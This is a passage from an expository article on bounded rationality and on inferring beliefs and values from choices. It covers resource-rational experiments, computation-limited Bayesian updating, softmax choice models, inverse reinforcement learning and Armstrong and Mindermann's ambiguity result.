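In 1988 the economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser formally studied when this regress of decisions would converge. In 1991 another economist, Barton Lipman, showed that under certain conditions one can represent the infinite series as a single choice by an agent who is uncertain where her own reasoning would lead. A theory of limited agents therefore need not be inconsistent. But a driver cannot use this result to decide when to stop deliberating, because a limited agent cannot survey infinitely many levels of reasoning.

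Russell and another computer scientist, Devika Subramanian, avoided the regress in 1995 by asking which *program* is best for a given machine to run in a given environment, rather than which act or computation is best. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E, the *bounded-optimal* program is the one with the highest V among all those M can run. V already accounts for time, since a program that computes for too long acts late and gets worse results. The program may include reasoning about when to stop if this improves its results, but it needs no further reasoning to justify doing so. An engineer, evolution or years of practice may have put that reasoning there.

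Their main example was a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Letters keep arriving, and the slower ways of reading a code are more accurate. For a more complicated machine, finding the best program might be harder than the original problem. They therefore proposed a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

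The best program depends on the environment it has to work in. If it will only ever be asked to factor 82,717, the best program prints "181 and 457" without calculating anything. Over all five-digit numbers, a program that tries to find factors may be better, though on a slow machine with a ten-second limit, the best program might give up immediately. Any bounded agent could be judged over many such ranges of problems, and the theory gives no rule for choosing among them. This choice matters less for a letter-sorting machine, which has a definite job, than for a person.

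### Machinery as well as beliefs and values

Suppose two drivers both have a credence of 0.3 in a jam and the same utilities for the two journeys. One thinks quickly and loses 5 units of utility by checking. The other thinks slowly and loses 15. She should check, because her expected utility is 81.6 − 5 = 76.6 if she does and 70 if she takes the motorway at once. He should take the motorway at once, because checking would lower his expected utility to 66.6. If her check suggests a jam, she will take the other road while he takes the motorway.

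If the drivers differ only in how long the check takes them, one could still describe the difference in terms of beliefs and values, because they care about delay and have beliefs about how long thinking takes. But if the slow driver cannot make the check at all, that inability is neither a belief nor a value. It is more like a limit on the commands a robot can issue. However, the movements a person can make stay fixed while she deliberates and only limit what she can choose, whereas the thoughts she can have also determine how her beliefs change.

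The normative reading now has two versions. The first assesses an act against the agent's information and values, and the second assesses how well she used her limited powers. If a person asked to factor 82,717 says "I don't know", she has not done what her beliefs and values imply is best, but she may have done what the best program for her brain would do. These judgements are compatible because the second depends on her cognitive limits as well as her beliefs and values.

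If steps of thinking count as updates, the psychological reading must also explain what determines which thought comes next. If the driver always had to decide this by weighing her beliefs and values, the regress would return, so at some level she must simply be disposed to consider one thing rather than another. This disposition works much like the habit that breaks a tie, and it need not involve an act of will.

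Cognitive machinery can also shape what people value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that someone who values obeying orders or copying her peers can find her best act with little effort, and that plans can save thought in the same way. It offers a similar explanation of the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 others, each green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win £1,000 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is green, but would rather win if it is green or blue than if it is red or blue. If money is all that matters, no credences make sense of both preferences, because the first requires green to be less likely than red and the second requires green to be more likely.

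In both choices, people prefer the bet whose chances they know. This preference would be useful to a bounded agent, because she could choose without working out how likely green is. That is a plausible explanation for the preference, but the choices alone are poor evidence for it, since people might instead avoid the other bets because they suspect a trick.

### Evidence that people ration their thinking

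Cognitive scientists have turned these ideas into a research method. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observed behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, narrow the search by asking which mechanism would make the best use of the mind's limited resources. A researcher specifies a task, a set of mental operations and how much of these resources each operation uses, then derives the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher looks for a missed constraint. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length treatment of the subject.

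In 2022 the same three psychologists and several colleagues published four experiments that used clicks to observe how people plan. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps, collecting rewards and punishments of between −10 and +10 points. The points were hidden, but participants could click to reveal them, with a three-second wait after each click. The web had only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so a participant's clicks revealed much more about her planning than her route did.

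The researchers calculated the best clicking strategy for any given cost per click. They fitted this cost and some random error to each participant, then tested the predictions on rounds they had not used for fitting. In the first experiment, 95 participants averaged 0.92 points less per round than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than if they had clicked at random. The optimal strategy best described 45 of them. Another 41 were better described by some version of a simple rule: keep exploring whichever route currently looks best. Since this rule is nearly optimal in such a web, the experiment could not show whether people were adapting to the task or always planned this way.

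The second experiment, with 298 participants, separated these possibilities by changing where the large rewards and punishments were. If they were all on the first step of each path, the efficient strategy was to look at every first step. If they were all at the end, it was to follow one path to its end before trying another. People changed their strategies accordingly. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and they usually looked at the end of the web first if the largest values were there. A strategy of valuing only one click at a time earned less and generally described people's behavior poorly.

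The participants also departed from the optimal strategy by clicking more often in the order in which the spider would travel. When the values were equally spread out, 92.4 per cent of their clicks followed that order, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. This did little harm to their performance, and it may be how people are used to planning. A more serious limitation is that the screen kept a record of everything they had found, so the experiments are little guide to how people plan when they have to remember it all. It is also unclear how people find such good strategies. The first web had over four billion possible states of knowledge, so nobody could have calculated the best strategy while playing. Participants presumably learned during practice or already had good habits.

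*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in problems that required planning for one to eight subgoals, people tended to plan only as far ahead as each problem required.

Russek and colleagues studied how long players thought about their moves in more than 12 million online chess games. They estimated how much a player could gain by thinking in a position from the difference in quality between the moves that the chess program Stockfish chose after a very shallow search and after a deep one. Players thought for longer where there was more to gain, and this relationship was stronger among better players. Stockfish does not think like a person, but other ways of estimating the benefit gave similar results. Because the games were not experiments, something else about these positions might have made players slow down. Still,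 the pattern is what one would expect if strong players were better at judging when more thought would help.

The same approach can explain why people change their beliefs too little. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, suppose that an agent wants to get as close as possible to the credences that Bayes' rule would give her, but that moving away from her old credences takes computation. If λ is the cost of each unit of change, the best compromise is

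new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^(1 ÷ (1 + λ)).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If λ is 0, the update follows Bayes' rule. As λ increases, the agent gives less weight to new evidence but still gives full weight to her old beliefs.

This can change which act looks best. Suppose a driver's credence that the motorway is jammed is 0.15, and she hears a radio report that is eight times as likely if there is a jam as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, her credence should rise to 0.59, which makes the motorway worth 41, less than the back road. If λ is 1, her credence rises only to 0.33, the motorway is still worth 67, and she stays on it.

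Zhu and colleagues compared the formula with experiments in which people see chips drawn from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and judge which bag it is. Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the evidence and the old odds. Across published analyses, the average weights were 0.47 for the evidence and 0.90 for the old odds. When Zhu and colleagues reanalysed 127 observations from four papers, they got 0.33 and 0.95. These figures fit the theory fairly well, although the theory requires a weight of 1 for the old odds and the 0.90 from published analyses is clearly lower. But people may also discount the evidence because they do not quite trust the experimenter's description of the bags.

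Zhu and colleagues also show that their model can reproduce how children's answers move closer to Bayes' rule with age. This is weaker support, because they assumed, without measuring it, that computation becomes steadily less demanding as children grow up. A later article, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), extends the theory and finds that its predictions agree with several models of how a mind might approximate Bayes' rule.

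Limited capacity may also explain why people sometimes do what they usually do when they have good reason not to. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) considers an agent for whom telling situations apart takes effort. Her best policy is to choose better options more often but not always, as in the softmax choice rule, and to lean towards whatever she does most often. Someone who usually leaves her umbrella at home may then leave it there on a wet day, even though she minds the rain as much as ever. If she did this often enough to show a pattern, an observer who knew about her limits could predict some behaviour that would otherwise look careless.

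### How people and language models allot effort

Researchers can also study how agents allot effort by counting how much text language models produce when they write out their reasoning before answering. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families 3,000 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to find which two of several variables determined an outcome. It could test one pair at a time, or go through the observations and eliminate every pair that did not fit.

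The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and switched to elimination as the number grew. They switched less for puzzles in which each observation rules out few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that a sensible use of resources can emerge without any explicit reward for saving effort. The evidence shows that the models changed methods, but it doesn't establish why. People also change methods as problems get larger, and the models could have picked up the habit from the human-written text they learned from, without weighing effort at all.

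Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates two things that earlier comparisons had combined: spending more effort on harder problems, and judging well when further effort on a problem is worthwhile. Wang first found that, across 400 visual puzzles, models tended to write more on those that took people longer, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some of the people who failed had apparently given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", even after Wang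 adjusted for length.

A test of intuitive reasoning showed the same pattern. The results for a third task, on relations between things, were less clear. Successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, and each model had made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the data cannot show whether a model writes more when it fails a problem than when it solves the same one. All the models in both studies are more than a year old.

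Even if models do persist for longer, they may not be wasting effort. A person who gives up saves time that she can use for something else. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for stopping early, so a long and probably hopeless attempt may be no worse by the standard it was trained on. The attempt may still be wasteful for whoever pays for the computing, so a judgement of efficiency depends heavily on whose standard is used.

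### Could any behaviour be made to look optimal?

If the driver skips the check that would improve her expected result by 11.6, a researcher who believes that people use their resources well can say that the time and effort of checking must have been worth at least that much to her. If she makes the check, the researcher can say they must have been worth less. In general, one can make any behaviour look optimal by assuming that the program that produced it used no resources and that every other program used too many. The theory then can't predict what people do, because it fits any behaviour, as it would if values were invented to fit each choice.

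The reply is that researchers can measure costs, or at least use one assumption about them to explain many observations. In the experiments with the spider, a single cost per click had to account for where each person looked, in what order, and when they stopped, including in rounds that the researchers had held back for testing. In chess, Russek and colleagues measured the cost to a player of using time on the clock. They criticize most earlier studies for assuming the cost instead of measuring it. A simple model built on the measured cost reproduced the broad pattern of when players thought for longer, though not every detail.

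Different costs can also lead to different predictions about behaviour, so researchers can find out if they have assumed the wrong kind. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next. Recent outcomes influenced their guesses even when the outcomes were independent, sometimes towards a repetition and sometimes away from it. The study compares several kinds of cost that updating might have, and each leads to a different pattern of influence.

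This reply answers the charge that the method can never fail, but not every study can rely on it. Zhu and colleagues assumed falling costs for children, which would have fitted almost any steady improvement. A good fit also doesn't prove that people are optimal. Researchers can use optimal strategies to find good hypotheses about the mind without believing that the mind is optimal, just as an engineer can learn about a real engine by comparing it with a frictionless one.

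Some behaviour seems not to fit this kind of explanation at all. In *Can resources save rationality?*, Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues describe "anti-Bayesian" updating, in which people change their minds in the opposite direction to the one the evidence supports. A perceptual example is the size-weight illusion. When two boxes of different sizes weigh the same, people expect the smaller one to be lighter, yet it feels heavier when they lift it. By Bayes' rule, their expectation should make it feel lighter.

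A shortage of computing power easily explains why someone would stop short of the right answer, but it is harder to see why it would make her move away from that answer. In the formula of Zhu and colleagues, the weight of the evidence can fall towards 0 as computation takes more resources, but it can never become negative. A defender could look for a different constraint that produces the reversal, perhaps in how the senses encode contrasts, but would need evidence for it besides the behaviour it was meant to explain.

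## Inferring beliefs and values from observed choices

An observer who watches the driver take the motorway cannot see her credence of 0.3 in a jam or the utility of 60 that she gives the back road. He has to infer them from what she does, and he can infer very little from one choice. The motorway was better for her by 70 to 60. If her credence in a jam had been 0.2 and the back road had been worth 70 to her, the motorway would still have been better by 10, at 80 to 70, and she would have made the same choice.

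He can learn more by offering her other choices. Suppose he offers her a small prize and lets her decide whether to win it if the motorway is jammed or if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she bets on the jam when 29 of the balls are red and on the urn when 31 are, her credence in a jam is about 0.3. He can then ask her to choose between the back road and a lottery that gives her either a clear motorway trip or a jammed one. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 60 per cent chance of the clear trip, the back road is worth 60 to her on a scale from 0 for a jammed motorway to 100 for a clear one.

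### Savage's theorem

Savage proved in 1954 that a method like this works for anyone whose preferences are consistent enough. In his theory, an act is any assignment of consequences to states. Taking the motorway, for example, assigns a quick trip to the state in which it is clear and a slow one to the state in which it is jammed. His main axioms require the following of an agent:

1. She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
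2. If two acts have the same consequence in some of the states, her preference between them does not depend on what that consequence is. Decision theorists usually call this the *sure-thing principle*.
3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers to get it in any particular event that she thinks possible.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
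5. If she prefers one act to another, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing what either act leads to in that event alone would not reverse her preference.

If the driver would rather bet on a jam than on a red ball, whatever the prize, the observer can conclude that she thinks a jam is more likely. Because there are always events as unlikely as he needs, he can use such comparisons to work out her exact probabilities, as he did roughly with the urn. By the theorem, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

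The theorem requires a lot of data, including preferences among acts that nobody could perform, such as one that gives the driver a clear run whenever the motorway is jammed. It also assigns no probabilities or utilities to people who violate the sure-thing principle, as many do. In Allais's example, the gambles L3 and L4 share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns them into L1 and L2, and most people's preference reverses, which violates the principle.

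### From choices to minds

The driver could satisfy every axiom without having these numbers in her head or calculating with them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is not one.

They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences among acts unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, but he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. The objection that nobody's mind could work like this relies on a psychological claim that the theorem does not supply, and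 people's preferences do not always fit their beliefs and desires. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk.

A theorist can close the gap by stipulating that utility only measures what people choose. Buchak points out in her review of Bermúdez that such utilities cannot explain what causes a choice and are of limited use for predicting new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests a better reply, which is that real beliefs and desires best explain why someone's preferences fit the theory so well. This is reasonable when the numbers also match what the person says and how she responds to news. It is weaker when choices are the only evidence, because other explanations may fit them equally well.

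*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes five other ways to represent the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser. Some look like changes of notation. For example, multiplying all the driver's credences by ten, so that certainty is 10 instead of 1, changes no comparison between acts, just as measuring her journey in metres instead of kilometres would change none.

Other descriptions of the same choices seem to describe a different person. Suppose that a driver has a credence of 0.84 in a clear motorway and 0.55 in a jam, and is cautious in Buchak's sense, with r(p) = p². Her caution reduces these credences to weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, so she chooses exactly as the original driver does. Her credences add up to more than 1, but an observer who rules her out for that reason is assuming that she is coherent rather than inferring it from her choices. Someone who thinks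 that credences are real states that help to cause choices has to say which description is true, unlike someone who regards credences only as a way of summarising preferences.

### Utilities that depend on the state

A rival description can also have coherent credences. In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated this with currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in each is 0.5. She must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second, since each equals a dollar. If a yen is instead worth the same to her in both cases, her credences are 0.6 and 0.4. An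 observer cannot tell from her bets which currency has the constant value.

We can do the same for the driver by changing her credence in a jam from 0.3 to 0.2. To compensate, we multiply the utility of every outcome with a jam by 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5, and the utility of every outcome with a clear motorway by 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875.

| | Clear motorway (0.8) | Jam (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | 87.5 | 0 |
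| Take the back road | 52.5 | 90 |

The motorway is still worth 0.8 × 87.5 = 70, and the back road 0.8 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 90 = 60. On this description, she thinks a jam is less likely but enjoys the back road much more when it lets her avoid one. The urn no longer helps, because the prize might also be worth 50% more to her in a jam. No other bet helps either, because each credence multiplied by its utility is the same as before.

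Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumed that a consequence has the same utility in every state. His axioms require the driver to rank consequences in the same order whether or not there is a jam, but they cannot ensure that the differences in utility between consequences also stay the same. One could describe the consequences more finely by counting "the back road, having missed a jam" as a separate one, but the theorem would then require her to have preferences about having missed a jam on days when there was none.

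Watching her update does not distinguish the two descriptions either. If she hears the radio report and applies Bayes' rule, her credence in a jam rises from 0.3 to 0.77 on the original description and from 0.2 to 0.67 on the new one. The motorway is then worth 22.6, against 60 for turning off, on the original description, and 29.2 against 77.5 on the new one. The ratio is the same, so both descriptions imply that she will turn off.

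In practice, someone who pays a lot for health insurance may think she is likely to fall ill, or she may think that money would matter more to her if she did. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines a general strategy for finding people's beliefs in such cases and concludes that it needs preferences that choices can't reveal. The observer could ask the driver whether she would rather be on the back road on a day with a jam or on a day without one. She can answer, but she can't make that choice because she does not control the traffic. He could also ask her how likely a jam is, but either way he has to trust what she says.

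Beliefs and values can be easier to infer from the choices of people who do not maximise expected utility than from the choices of those who do. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can often determine both beliefs and state-dependent utilities in general models of people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, as many do in the Ellsberg paradox.

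### The softmax rule

Savage's agent never makes a mistake, but actual people do not always choose the better option. The usual way to allow for this is the *softmax rule*, also called the Boltzmann model, which goes back to work that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. The probability of choosing an option A is

P(A) = exp(β × U(A)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options).

U is an option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes nearly certain to take the best option. With two options, the formula simplifies to

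P(better option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their expected utilities. If β is 0.1, a driver with a gap of 10 takes the motorway 73 per cent of the time.

The rule adds noise to choices in a way that follows from a simple assumption about limited thinking. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) present the derivation in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. The agent has default probabilities, with which she would choose if she made no effort. Departing from them requires her to process information, which carries a penalty of 1 ÷ β times the divergence between her actual probabilities and the default ones. Active inference uses the same measure of divergence to compare outcomes with goals.

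Suppose the driver's default is to take each road half the time, and let p be the probability that she takes the motorway. She chooses p to maximise

70p + 60(1 − p) − (1 ÷ β) × [p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2(1 − p))].

Slightly raising p, the probability that she takes the motorway, increases her expected value by 10 per unit of probability and her processing penalty by (1 ÷ β) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) per unit. Her best p makes these two rates equal, so p ÷ (1 − p) = exp(10β), which is the softmax rule. If β is 0.1, always taking the motorway would give her 70 − 6.9 = 63.1 after the penalty, and tossing a coin would give her 65. Taking the motorway 73 per cent of the time gives her 66.2, the most she can get.

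If the driver always took the better road, the observer would learn only which one she preferred. When she sometimes makes mistakes, he can also infer something about the strength of her preference from how often she makes them. But he can infer only the gap in utility multiplied by β. A gap of 5 with a β of 0.2 and a gap of 1 with a β of 1 both lead her to take the better road 73 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for one person in constant conditions, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but it matters when he compares people or occasions. If she takes the motorway only 62 per cent of the time when she is tired, he can't tell whether she cares half as much which road she takes or chooses half as reliably.

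Habits add another ambiguity. In general, the odds of choosing the motorway are the default odds multiplied by exp(β × gap). A driver with no preference between the roads, but whose default is to take the motorway 73 per cent of the time, behaves just like the one who prefers it by 10.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski apply the idea to people who accept or reject edits that an AI assistant proposes. In their model, people are by default more likely to reject an edit the more it changes, because large changes are hard to check. A programmer may therefore reject a rewrite because she dislikes it, or because she would like it but cannot easily tell whether it is good. An assistant can tell these explanations apart by varying the size of its proposals. The most informative proposals are those she is more likely to reject than accept. With the numbers from one of their illustrations, the best test of how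 hard she finds it to check changes is a proposal that she would accept only about 17 per cent of the time.

The ordinary softmax rule with equal defaults ignores how hard an option is to evaluate. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the path to the orange star takes more searching to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the orange path is no longer than before. The softmax rule cannot explain this change, because the true values of the two routes have not changed.

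### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn what somebody is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act to maximise its total reward. A reward function gives a number to each act in each situation, and the total reward serves as utility. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000.

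When a driver's options change, inferring her rewards is more useful than copying her behaviour. A machine that had only learned to take the motorway when she does would be no help if a new bypass opened. If it had learned how much she minds delay and how much she likes woods, it could work out whether the bypass would suit her.

According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early methods selected rewards on which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people choose by the softmax rule, which treats mistakes as random. This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a smoker who wants to give up relapses every weekend, her inferred preferences will include smoking at weekends, because random errors would not form such a regular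 pattern.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, even when the agent is perfectly rational. Some differ only in their zero point or unit, which is harmless. Others remain possible because the observer has not seen enough choices. If the driver has never had to choose between a fast ugly road and a slow pretty one, the observer cannot tell which she would prefer, but he could find out by watching her in more places. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when the agent may be irrational, there is a further ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

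### Values or mistakes

Suppose an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation and exactly how the environment works. The observer wants to divide the agent's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the rewards into actions, including all the agent's biases. Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour from it, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

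Most of these combinations are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The driver wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does in each situation.
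- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the act with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and she always takes the act with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Any explanation of her behaviour can be turned into a program that computes the behaviour with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd explanations takes only a few more lines to write than the behaviour does, so all three are close to the simplest possible. The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate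 than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like this.

A different argument shows that the observer cannot even use simplicity to tell whether he has the driver's values reversed. If he reverses all the rewards in the correct explanation and replaces the planner with one that reverses them again before using them, the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. This explanation implies that the driver hates arriving on time but plans so badly that she fails to be late.

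The claim that the correct explanation is more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how much people's judgements of rationality vary. Results of this kind also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character. But these reservations do little to help the observer, who has no reason to expect such a language. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed explanation would be about as simple as the correct one in any ordinary language.

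This is less of a problem for the modelling reading than it may seem, because all these explanations make the same predictions. The observer in the theorem could predict everything the driver does before he began to explain it. But he cannot call any of her acts a mistake, or help her to get what she wants. If he acts on her behalf without further assumptions, then for any plan he chooses, there is a reward function compatible with her behaviour under which the plan falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

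He needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as approximately rational. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He needs such assumptions even if he asks her what she wants, because her answers are part of her behaviour. He can infer what she wants from them only if he assumes that people usually answer such questions honestly and know what they want.

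Ordinary people make such assumptions all the time. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas note that 18-month-old children can work out what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. People often agree about one another's goals and errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance would rule out the driver who hates being on time, but not the driver who is rewarded for whatever she does. To rule her out, the observer also has to assume that people sometimes get things wrong. Resource-rational analysis could predict where people will make errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to apply to all human planning. They also object that it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

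### Estimating a particular limit

A more modest approach is to assume the agent has one specific kind of limit and to estimate how severe it is. Jacob and colleagues assume the agent thinks by a known procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. The agent's *budget* is the number of steps it takes. The observer looks for the combination of rewards and budgets that makes the observed choices most probable. This is quick to compute, because running the procedure for 20 steps also gives the choice an agent with any smaller budget would have made.

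Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on artificial agents in a maze with five exits, each with a different value. The agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The researchers then compared how often several models predicted the next move correctly.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every agent looks 0 moves ahead | 5% |
| Every agent looks 20 moves ahead | 16% |
| Softmax rule | 20% |
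| Estimated budgets | 44% |

The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly under ideal conditions, where the agents really did think in the way it assumed. It was still wrong about more than half the moves, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes about how much the agents valued each exit. So the method was much better at inferring the agents' budgets than their values.

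Next they studied 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A thoughtful speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is an even clearer purple. The method described the least successful pairs as speaking only literally, and the more successful ones as sometimes thinking about how the listener would interpret a word. But it predicted the intended colour barely better than a softmax model when the researchers grouped players by skill (84.0 against 83.9 per cent), and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.7 against 83.5 per cent).

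In chess, the method inferred that stronger players search more, and that people search more when they have more time or face a stronger opponent. These expected patterns are some evidence that the budgets measure something real. The method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent or slightly less for a rival model that varied how players search rather than how much. But nearly all chess players want to win, and the researchers estimated the value of positions separately before they estimated any budgets. The chess results therefore do not show that one can learn someone's values and limits together.

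A limit can also affect what an agent believes. Someone who has forgotten where she last used her phone may search several unlikely places, and the search makes sense given what she remembers. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models agents whose memories of what they saw and did decay over time. Such an agent applies Bayes' rule to its faulty memories and chooses well given the resulting beliefs. Because an old memory can change at any moment, the agent's beliefs can shift without new evidence.

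Their test is a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to remember it to know which arm to take at the top. The observer sees everything the agent sees and does, but not what it remembers. The observer considers many possible degrees of forgetfulness, simulates what an agent with each degree might remember, and gives more weight to the degrees that make the agent's actions more probable.

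Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the agent forgets the object 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that when the agent has forgotten, it guesses which arm to take. The less forgetful agent would take the wrong arm 5 per cent of the time and the more forgetful one 25 per cent of the time. If he sees the agent take the wrong arm, he should become 83 per cent confident that it is the more forgetful kind. In the simulations, fewer than 100 steps were enough to estimate the agent's forgetfulness accurately.

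This method infers beliefs by assuming that the agent's goal is known. Without this assumption, the observer could explain a wrong turn as a preference for that arm of the maze. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers values instead, by assuming that the agent knows how its environment works. The memory model also requires the observer to know the layout of the maze and the general way memories decay. In a simulation, researchers know these facts because they built them in, but for a person they would also have to find them out.

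Researchers commonly test methods for inferring beliefs and values by simulating agents with known beliefs, values and limits, then checking whether the method recovers them. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simple laboratory tasks. It also separates an agent's decisions from its observed actions, so that an accidental response is not treated as a change of mind. A successful test shows that the data would be enough to recover the agent's beliefs, values and limits if the model were correct, but it does not show that people work as the model assumes.

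Interventions provide better evidence. If a reminder of the object sends the agent to the correct arm, the earlier wrong turn was probably a failure of memory. If the agent still takes the wrong arm, it may want something else. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the agent could have wanted the wrong arm all along and been confused by the reminder. To reject that explanation, the observer has to assume that true information usually helps agents get what they want.

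## Testing the description on people, animals and language models

An observer who has inferred the driver's beliefs and values from her choices can't use the same choices to test whether beliefs and values explain them. To test the modelling reading, he has to measure her beliefs and values in some other way, predict what she will do, and see whether she does it. For example, he could ask her how likely a jam is, and pay her for arriving on time so he knows roughly what each outcome is worth to her.

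Suppose she says the chance of a jam is 30 per cent, which makes the motorway better by 70 to 60, but she takes the back road. Her beliefs and values may not have determined her choice, or she may have answered carelessly, remembered last week's accident a minute after answering, or disliked motorways for reasons the payment did not cover. Researchers who find such a mismatch have to work out whether people failed to act on their beliefs and values or the study failed to measure them.

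### Games with stated beliefs

In the simplest tests, two people play a game for money. Each chooses one of three acts without knowing the other's choice, and their choices determine what each earns. Suppose a player's first act pays 80 if her opponent chooses his first act and 20 otherwise, while her second act always pays 40 and her third always pays 30. If she thinks her opponent is 50 per cent likely to choose his first act, her own first act is worth 50 on average, more than either alternative, so it is the *best response* to her belief. A player who chose at random would choose the best response a third of the time.

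In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games of this size and state how likely they thought each of their opponent's choices was. On average, people failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Using a statistical model that allowed for random errors, the researchers still rejected the hypothesis that the choices and stated beliefs were consistent. The stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices. Roughly, people treated their opponents as more strategic when predicting their choices than when playing against them.

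In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) found that the rate of best responses in these games was 52 per cent, and 59 per cent when people stated their beliefs before acting. The difference should have been much larger if people had no beliefs about their opponents until they were asked.

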